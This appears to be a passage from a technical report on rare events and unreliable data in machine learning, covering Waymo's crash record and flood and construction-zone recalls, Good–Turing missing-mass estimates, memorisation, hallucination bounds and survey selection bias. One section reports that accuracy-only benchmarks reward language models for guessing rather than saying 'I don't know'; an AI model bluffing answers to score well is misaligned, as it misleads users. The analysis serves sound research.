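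In an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo supplied the mileage, because the law doesn't require companies to report it. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample there was small.

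The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS comparison excludes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Waymo answers the point about empty cars with its airbag figures. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that deployed them fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

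The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets they use. But it applies to the overall mix of situations on those streets, which are mostly common ones. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways, and the company acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall.

### Unfamiliar situations on the road

A large fleet meets rare events often. At 4 million miles a week, an event that happens once in a million miles comes up about four times a week, and one that happens once in 100 million miles about twice a year. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes handling "one in a million events" every week. Waymo equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human driving lifetimes, so most people would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in their lives. The company also relies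 on simulated driving because it can't find every unusual case on the road (see *Ways to obtain the missing evidence, or to act without it*).

A growing fleet also reveals more failures. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars repeatedly encountering situations they were not prepared for, and reports Waymo's reply that the rate of such problems is falling. The number of incidents can rise even as the rate falls. If mileage triples while the rate per mile halves, the number of incidents rises by 50%.

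On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco. It affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The company told Bloomberg that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. But Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo could not keep up with the number of requests, and that stopped cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo had the fleet pull over, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It later announced a software update to let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", and changes to its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

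A single dark signal was a familiar problem, but thousands at once were not. That day's records contain 7,000 examples of a dark signal but one of a citywide power cut, so they provide only one example of the overload that stopped the cars.

Freeway construction zones exposed a different gap in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some had failed to recognise the zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo's earlier measures evidently did not cover this version of the problem.

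Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help, and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Flooding was harder to fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Transport Topics reports that the water swept it into a creek. Since the car had detected the danger, the failure was in its response. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, kept its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high.

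A month later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The interim measure relied partly on official weather alerts, and The Next Web reports that this flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any. One passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo got stuck in floodwater three times on a single trip, once after driving into it at normal speed. Waymo paused its service in several cities and said it was working on more software safeguards. The company did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

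## Many kinds of rare event and the share never seen

A driverless car can meet many unusual situations besides dark traffic signals, closed ramps and flooded roads, and nobody has a complete list. A developer who knows how much data each listed event needs must still ask how often the car will meet one that isn't on the list. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared in the data.

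### Counting the kinds that appeared once

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass while working on the German Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose kind i has probability pᵢ and the observations are independent. As with a single rare event, all n of them miss this kind with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected missing mass, as Berend and Kontorovich (2011) write it in *The Missing Mass Problem*, is therefore

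$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

The chance that the kind appears exactly once is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n observations could be the one that shows it. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{kinds seen exactly once}]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1} = \mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}]$$

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations, which is almost the same as after n. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

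Suppose an engineer sorts 20 unusual incidents from a fleet's records by kind. Eight involve debris, five a dark signal and three a flooded road. A loose horse, a burst water main, a parade and a film set appear once each. Four of the 20 incidents are the only ones of their kind, so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 4/20, or 20%.

The estimate doesn't show which kinds of event are missing or how harmful they would be. The missing 20% could be inflatable toys or collapsed bridges. The estimate depends on how the engineer sorts the incidents. If the three floods count as three different kinds (deep, shallow and fast-flowing), seven kinds have appeared only once and the estimate rises to 35%. The estimate also covers only events from the same source as the data, so an estimate from summer data leaves out snow.

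The Good–Turing estimate is typically off by around 1/√n, so it is unreliable when the missing mass is much smaller than that. If every kind in the data appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but new kinds may still exist. The rule of three limits the probability of any one absent kind named in advance, but not the total probability of all absent kinds. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass with a small percentage error for every possible distribution. Good–Turing does achieve a small percentage error when the probabilities fall off slowly, roughly as a power of i. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that its error in this case shrinks at the best possible rate.

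### How the shape of the list sets the pace

If there are finitely many kinds, the missing mass eventually falls exponentially as n grows. Its expected value is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of the rarest kind. This bound stays high until n is well above 1/p, so when p is very small, the bound is useful only for very large n.

An endless list behaves differently. Suppose the probability of the i-th kind is 0.608/i², where 0.608 makes the probabilities add up to one. After n observations, most kinds with probability well above 1/n have appeared, and most well below it have not. The dividing line is near i = 0.78√n, and the kinds beyond it have a total probability of about 0.78/√n. A more careful calculation gives an expected missing mass of about 0.69/√n.

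| Observations | Missing mass with 1,000 equally probable kinds | Missing mass with an endless list falling as 1/i² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.69% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.069% |

On the endless list, halving the missing mass takes four times as much data. New kinds also keep appearing. After 10,000 observations, about 138 kinds have appeared, 69 of them only once. After a million, about 1,380 have appeared, and half of them, about 690, have still been seen only once.

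The decline can be slower still. For any sequence that falls towards zero, however slowly, Berend and Kontorovich construct a distribution whose expected missing mass stays above that sequence at every sample size n. More data from the same source always brings the missing mass towards zero, but a developer can't predict how fast without assuming something about how probability is distributed across the events.

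### Why learners memorise single examples

A distribution is long-tailed when many rare kinds together make up a substantial share of it. On such data, a learner's accuracy depends partly on how it handles kinds it has seen only once. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the learner has to memorise the labels of these single examples. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner predicts it after training on the full dataset but probably would not after training without that example.

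Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. Suppose a subpopulation contributes a single example to a dataset of n. If its true frequency is about 1/n, similar cases are likely to come up later, and remembering the label will help with all of them. If it is far rarer, remembering the label is almost useless. A learner can't tell from a single example which is true, so it can benefit from the useful examples only by memorising the useless ones too. It must also memorise some mislabelled examples, because nothing else in the data would correct their labels.

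In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds with frequencies proportional to 1/i, and a dataset of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, so the missing mass is also about 17%. With ten equally common classes, a guess about an unseen kind is wrong nine times in ten, so the lowest achievable error rate is about 15%. A learner that fails to fit the single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. Memorising those examples removes the extra 7 points, but only new data or a helpful pattern could reduce the 15%.

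As evidence, Feldman points to differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect a model and so prevents memorisation. Private training lowered networks' accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. It also adds random noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

Later work gives the theory qualified support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a separate proof, based on information theory, that high accuracy requires memorising single examples. It also notes that the proof's setting may not resemble typical datasets, and that memorisation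 can do harm when many labels are wrong. According to *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, some memorised examples from the tail do not help with any test case. This follows from Feldman's argument, but it makes the amount a network has memorised a poor guide to how well it handles rare situations.

### Facts a language model saw once

Facts also have a long tail. Einstein's birthday is on many web pages, while an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a fact arbitrary if a model can't work it out from any rule or pattern, as with most birthdays. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn.

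In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, they connect arbitrary facts to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. Their argument has four steps:

1. Assume ideal training data, in which each document states one true fact and the documents are independent of one another.
2. By Good–Turing, the share of those facts that appear exactly once is roughly the probability that the next document would state a fact absent from the training data.
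3. A calibrated model must give about this much probability to statements it has not seen. Calibrated here means that the statements to which the model gives a particular probability make up a matching share of real text.
4. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

The last step assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) sets out this strong assumption.

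Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer, E the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, and δ the model's miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

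$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Suppose 20% of the examples in a birthday dataset appear only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so 2/E is about 0.005. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the model must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With one million examples, the minimum is only about 8%, because the third term is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly 20%, so the bound is nearly exact for very large datasets.

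They argue that δ should be small after pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the model's more likely answers up or down by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training would normally make such a simple adjustment.

### The option to abstain

A model could still avoid false statements by always replying "I don't know", or by answering only from a reliable database and abstaining otherwise. The bound wouldn't apply to such a model because it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that false statements are avoidable, and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. A model that abstains still lacks the missing knowledge.

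Developers can teach a model to abstain after pretraining, but common tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under such scoring, guessing earns slightly more on average than abstaining. With a one-point deduction for wrong answers, the same guess would lose 0.99 points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for errors, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. The same team again concludes that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature*.

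### A controlled test

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the link between facts that appear only once in the training data and false statements by the model. The first experiments used very simple models that predict each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the share of training facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records stayed well below the share of facts that appeared once because miscalibration rose at the same time.

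They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. In one, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training cut false statements by about 40%. The models became overconfident about the repeated facts, so they generated those facts more often and made fewer guesses. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

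No model learned a new fact from the repetition. T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions levelled off after the change, whereas ordinary training kept improving it. A lower rate of false statements is therefore not evidence that a model is missing less knowledge.

### Objections to the bound

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is often false. A person's nationality makes some birthplaces much more likely than others, and systematic facts can be worked out even if they never appeared in the training data. Kalai and Vempala accept that their argument gives no reason to expect false statements about systematic facts, or about facts that usually appear several times.

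The share of facts seen once is also hard to measure in practice. Kalai and Vempala note that developers work hard to remove duplicate text from training data. This leaves more facts that appear only once, so a count on the cleaned data would overstate the missing mass.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine a version of the original bound that drops the assumption of equal expected probabilities. That version subtracts a term that grows with the number of documents. If there were a million unseen statements for every true one, the bound would become useless after about a million documents, leaving open whether enough data would eliminate false statements. Das and Srivastava prove a new bound without this weakness, based on the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Under the remaining assumptions, a model that innovates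 will almost certainly make some false statements, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone will not prevent this. Poor calibration therefore helps only if it stops the model from saying new things.

Another objection is that false statements, though inevitable, can become too rare to matter. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that guaranteeing this requires some advance knowledge of how long users' inputs will be. Without it, for any training method and any amount of data, there is a case in which at least half the outputs are false. According to the paper, this knowledge is easy to obtain. The objection is consistent with the fact that missing mass also falls to zero eventually, but it doesn't show that enough text exists.

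### How frequency and model size affect recall

Kalai and Vempala expected most scholarly references to appear several times in training data, so their bound gives little reason to think models would invent them, but models do. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 language models for ten references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references were real, and another model judged whether they were relevant. Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other authors validated it against human reviewers.

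Scores ran from 0 to 1 and rose with the size of the model and the number of scholarly works on the topic. These two factors explained 60% of the variation among 16 models. In the middle of the range, ten times as many works on a topic went with a score about 0.12 higher, and ten times as many parameters with a score about 0.37 higher. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for one with 405 billion. These are correlations, and the number of published works is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training text.

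Closing the gap between common and rare topics by making models larger would be too expensive. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic.

Li (2026) found a similar pattern in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, although they had improved greatly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that reasoning methods can be compressed but arbitrary facts have to be stored one by one. If so, language models lack some facts that were in their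 training data because they have too few parameters to store them.

A model may fail to recall even a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. The table shows how one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, did on facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the pages.

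| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled after written reasoning | About 96% | About 83% |

Most of the failures on these facts came from recall rather than missing data, and letting the model reason first fixed many of them. But even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page is fairly prominent, and other sites often copy it, so the result does not show that models have stored facts that appeared once in an obituary.

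In retrieval, a model looks up documents before answering. Whether this can help depends on why the model failed. Kalai and Vempala suggest consulting a database of facts even if it contains only the training data, which would help with facts the model saw but can't recall. If a fact was absent from the training data, the model needs a source that contains it. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for the rarest topics but did not test it. Kalai and colleagues warn that when a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards guessing.

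Frequency affects a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. In most of the model families that *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) examined, larger models had better-calibrated confidence in their factual answers. But *Popular but Wrong* (2025) points out that a model may produce a name because the name appeared often in its training data, even when it is the wrong answer. Adjusting confidence for the popularity of the names involved cut average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 across six models and three datasets, but did not supply the right answers.

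## How faulty or unrepresentative data mislead a model

The calculations of how much data a rare event needs assumed that every example is correct, independent of the others, and typical of the situations where the model will be used. Real datasets often break these assumptions, and a model's uncertainty can then shrink as data accumulate while its error stays the same.

### Examples that share an error

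Suppose a developer estimates an average, such as a car's stopping distance, from n measurements. Each has variance σ², and any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n terms of σ², one for each measurement, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

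As n grows, the second term approaches zero but rσ² remains, because averaging cancels the measurements' separate errors but not the error they share. Measurements share an error when, for example, they all come from the same badly calibrated sensor.

The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance. Here it is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. A correlation of 0.01 therefore limits the effective sample size to 100, no matter how large n is. A model that assumes independence calculates a standard error of σ/√n, which keeps shrinking as n grows. The table uses σ = 1 and normally distributed errors.

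| Measurements | Effective sample size | Actual standard error | Standard error assuming independence | Chance that the model's 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.105 | 0.032 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 2% |

The developer can't find the error by inspecting the measurements, because it shifts them all by the same amount. A second sensor would reveal it.

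More often, examples depend on one another only within groups, such as the frames of one video clip. If the groups are independent and each contains m examples, the effective sample size of n examples is n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between examples in the same group. A million frames from 1,000 equally long clips, with a correlation of 0.5 within each clip, are worth about 2,000 independent frames. Making every clip ten times longer would add almost nothing to the effective sample size if the correlation stayed the same, but collecting ten times as many clips would raise it to about 20,000. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, so they add no information. If copies of a training image also end up in the test set, they make the network look more accurate than it is.

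Labels can depend on one another even when the images are independent. Gruber and colleagues point out that one person usually labels many images, so that person's habits affect all of those labels, and that volunteers may choose which images they label. When several people label the same image, developers often keep only the majority answer, which discards information about how much the labellers disagreed.

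### How selection biases an average

Larger datasets can also mislead when a case's chance of being included depends on the quantity being measured. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derives an exact formula for the resulting error in an average.

Take a population of N people, each with a value G. In an election poll, G could be 1 for a candidate's supporters and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for people who answer the poll and 0 for the rest, and let f = n/N be the share who answer. If E denotes an average over the whole population, the average among those who answer is E(RG)/E(R). Subtracting the true average, E(G), gives the error:

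$$\frac{E(RG)}{E(R)} - E(G) = \frac{E(RG) - E(R)E(G)}{E(R)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

The covariance is the correlation ρ between R and G multiplied by their standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

The formula requires the recorded answers to be true, but makes no assumption about how people came to answer. A small random sample of size m has a mean squared error of about σ_G²/m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the effective sample size:

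$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election, supposing that all the polls together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimates that the correlation between answering a poll and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. The formula then gives (0.01/0.99)/0.005², or about 404, so the 2.3 million answers would estimate Trump's support about as accurately as a random sample of 400 people.

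In an evenly split electorate, a correlation this small arises if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of other voters answer the polls. The polls would then show 47.5% support for Trump instead of the true 50%. The usual 95% margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than 0.07 percentage points, so the estimate is about 76 standard errors from the true value.

If both response rates doubled to 1.9% and 2.1%, the polls would have twice as many answers but would still show 47.5%. The effective sample size would still be about 400, while the reported margin of error would shrink by 29%. Pollsters can't estimate ρ from the answers alone, because everyone in the dataset answered. They can calculate it once the election reveals the true average.

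Size helps when a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares official records covering 80% of a population with a random survey that contacts 1% and gets answers from 60% of those people. The records give the more accurate average unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey.

### Surveys of vaccine uptake

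Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested this reasoning in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. They took three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine and compared the answers with counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
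|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 percentage points |

In April, the Delphi–Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10. A random sample of ten people has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, which is close to the survey's actual error. By May, the Household Pulse's effective sample size was more than 99% below its actual size, so fewer than 750 random responses would have been as accurate. The 95% interval from Axios–Ipsos contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the Household Pulse interval missed it in almost every round. The CDC's counts may be wrong, but a 5% error would still leave Delphi–Facebook's estimate 14 to 20 points too high.

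Delphi–Facebook recruited from Facebook's active users and adjusted the results for age and gender, but not for education or race. It under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The missing adjustments can't be the whole explanation, because the Household Pulse adjusted for both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political allegiance and living in a rural area may also have mattered.

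Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys checked against the CDC figure also missed it. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, and 24 of those 29 were too high. Axios–Ipsos did well because it recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access to those who had none.

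### From averages to predictions

These effective sample sizes apply to averages. They don't carry over directly to neural networks, which predict the outcome y for a given input x, so a network trained on 2.3 million selectively collected examples may predict much better than one trained on 400 random examples. Meng treats individual predictions as a separate, harder problem.

Gruber and colleagues show what selection does to such a prediction. With unlimited data, the model learns

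$$p(y \mid x, \text{selected}) = \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{selected} \mid x)}\; p(y \mid x)$$

The fraction is 1 if selection depends only on the inputs. Suppose graduates answer a vaccine survey more often than other people, but at each level of education the vaccinated and the unvaccinated are equally likely to answer. A model that receives education as an input can then learn the correct vaccination rate at every level, even though the survey's overall average is wrong. Its estimates will be less certain for groups with few respondents, but more responses will reduce that uncertainty.

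Now suppose vaccinated people are twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people with the same education. Where the true rate is 50%, the model learns 67%, and more responses only reduce its uncertainty about that figure. A misspecified model can go wrong even when selection depends only on the inputs, because its best fit depends on which inputs are common (see *When the limit lies in the model*).

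Developers who search for rare events can easily introduce this bias. If a fleet of cars saves footage only after hard braking, its recordings will contain many pedestrians who stepped into the road and few who stayed on the pavement. A network trained on these recordings will overestimate how often pedestrians step out. Test footage saved under the same rule would have the same bias, so the test would not reveal the mistake.

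The developer can correct the bias if they know every selection probability and none is zero. For example, if the fleet also saves a random one in 1,000 of the other clips, each of those clips should get a weight of 1,000 in training. When people decide whether to take part, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Meng warns that such weighting is very sensitive to errors in the probabilities, because an estimate slightly too close to zero can give one example an enormous weight.

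### Wrong labels

Suppose photographs show clearly whether each road is flooded, but labellers pick the wrong answer at random 10% of the time. A network trained on unlimited data with these labels gives the correct answer a probability of 90%. The entropy split then yields 0.325 nats of aleatoric uncertainty, although the photographs leave no doubt about the answer.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, classifies wrong labels as aleatoric uncertainty. That is reasonable if the task is to predict what a labeller will write. But if the task is to tell whether the road is flooded, the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and is mechanism-reducible, because more careful labelling would remove it.

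Random errors do more damage when one class is rare. For two classes, Gruber and colleagues show that a model trained on faulty labels learns

$$P(\text{labelled flooded} \mid x) = P(\text{flooded} \mid x) + P(\text{false alarm} \mid x) - P(\text{miss} \mid x)$$

If labellers get the same percentage of each class wrong, the false positives and false negatives cancel out only when the classes are equally probable. Suppose one in 1,000 photographs of a certain kind shows a flooded road, and labellers get 2% of each class wrong. They will label about 21 in 1,000 as flooded, and about 95% of those labels will be wrong. The network learns a rate about 21 times the true one, and a larger dataset with the same error rates doesn't correct it.

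Random errors in the data increase a model's estimate of noise, but consistent errors may not show up in its uncertainty estimates. If labellers mark every road under shallow, clear water as dry, the network learns to classify such roads as dry. As examples accumulate, its estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both fall towards zero, even though it misclassifies these roads every time.

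### Missing input variables

Missing knowledge can also look like noise when the inputs leave out something that affects the outcome. If z is the missing variable, Gruber and colleagues split the variance that remains after observing x into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, z] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x])^2\big]$$

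Both averages are over the values of z that could occur with x. The first part would remain even if the model could observe z. The second part comes from not observing z, but a model without z includes it in its estimate of the noise.

Suppose a car predicts its stopping distance at a fixed speed but cannot detect ice, which covers the road 1% of the time.

| | Dry road | Icy road | Prediction without an ice sensor |
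|---|---|---|---|
| Average stopping distance | 20 m | 60 m | 20.4 m |
| Standard deviation | 2 m | 15 m | 4.7 m |

About 72% of the variance in the last column comes from not knowing whether there is ice. Recording more stops without an ice sensor would only make the estimates of 20.4 m and 4.7 m more precise. The model overstates the noise on dry roads. On ice, its prediction is about 40 m too short, and its noise estimate is less than a third of the true value. Gruber and colleagues prove more generally that a model that lacks a variable can underestimate the noise in some cases while overestimating it in others.

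If the developer fits an ice sensor, the model can learn that 72%. About 100 of its first 10,000 stops would be on ice, enough to estimate the average there with a standard error of 1.5 m. A noisy sensor gives only part of this benefit, and the benefit shrinks toward zero as the noise increases.

### Experiments that change quality but not quantity

In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) measured the effect of wrong labels by replacing 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones while keeping the number of images fixed. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, and measured uncertainty on correctly labeled test images. They then divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate (mutual information) by the percentage change in the aleatoric estimate.

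When they trained every layer of a Bayesian network on the faulty labels, the absolute value of this ratio never exceeded 0.04, so almost all of the effect appeared as aleatoric uncertainty. They also froze the earlier layers of a pretrained network and trained only a new Bayesian layer on top. On CIFAR-10, the ratio for this design was 1.83 with 10% random labels and 0.74 with 50%, so a large part of the effect appeared as epistemic uncertainty.

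Toure and Stephens treat a ratio of zero as ideal, which is debatable. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n, so noisier labels should leave more epistemic uncertainty when n is fixed. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) uses this effect. In one run on Fashion-MNIST, the experimenters gave all the trousers random labels and removed all the bags from the training set. They compared an estimator that ignores differences in noise between regions with one that accounts for them. The comparison can help a developer decide whether to collect more examples or correct the labels.

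Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, studied a more systematic error. They trained networks to identify which of six proteins binds to an artificial DNA sequence. The researchers swapped the labels of two proteins in half of those proteins' examples, so the labels no longer distinguished the two. This lowered the best achievable accuracy on correctly labelled test data to 83%, however many such examples a developer collected. Actual accuracy fell from 93–96% to 77–80%, except in one run, where it was 67%.

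The spread among each method's predictions rose most for the two affected proteins. The table shows average log-scale changes as approximate multiples.

| Method | Rise for the two swapped proteins | Rise for the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | 90 times | 9 times |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74 times | 3 times |
| Deep ensemble | 28 times | 12 times |

The increase shows where something is wrong, but a developer who responded by collecting more data would get more swapped labels and stay below the 83% limit. The other four proteins were affected too, probably because all six share the network's early layers.

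In another experiment, Saran and colleagues used real data on three RNA-binding proteins. They compared a balanced dataset with a larger one that had about ten times as many examples of one protein, nearly three times as many of another, and almost the same number (about 820) of the third. With the larger dataset, the deep ensemble became more confident when it predicted any of the three, including the third. The Bayesian network became about 23 times more uncertain when it predicted the third protein. Better shared layers might justify some of the ensemble's extra confidence, but its uncertainty estimate did not reflect that the third protein had become relatively rare.

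### Rare examples that look like mistakes

Developers often clean a dataset by removing examples that a partly trained network fits badly, since a wrong label usually produces a high loss. A correctly labelled example of a rare situation can also produce a high loss, because the network has seen few others like it.

Suppose a training set of a million photographs includes 10,000 with wrong labels and 100 correctly labelled photographs of flooded roads. A filter removes the 20,000 photographs with the highest loss, including 9,000 of the mislabelled ones and all 100 of the flooded roads. The share of wrong labels falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and average accuracy will probably improve, but the network can no longer learn about flooded roads.

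According to *CARE* (2026), methods for noisy labels tend to discard valuable examples of rare classes, while methods for rare classes assume clean labels and may amplify label errors. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) adds that heavy label noise makes mislabelled examples hard to distinguish from rare ones. Correcting labels automatically is not a safe alternative. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that correction works less well on rare classes and can introduce new errors there.

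Removing suspect examples can still help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than the extra data do good (*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, 2025). For rare classes, it is safer to have a person check the suspect examples before deletion.

Leaving out data can help even when all of it is correct. Pickering and Sapsis (2024), in *Information FOMO*, trained networks to predict the greatest height that simulated waves would reach. With randomly chosen examples, the error rose after 1,500 examples and didn't return to about the same level until 15,000. They link this instability to extreme events. In a simpler problem, it disappeared when they removed the extremes from the function being learned.

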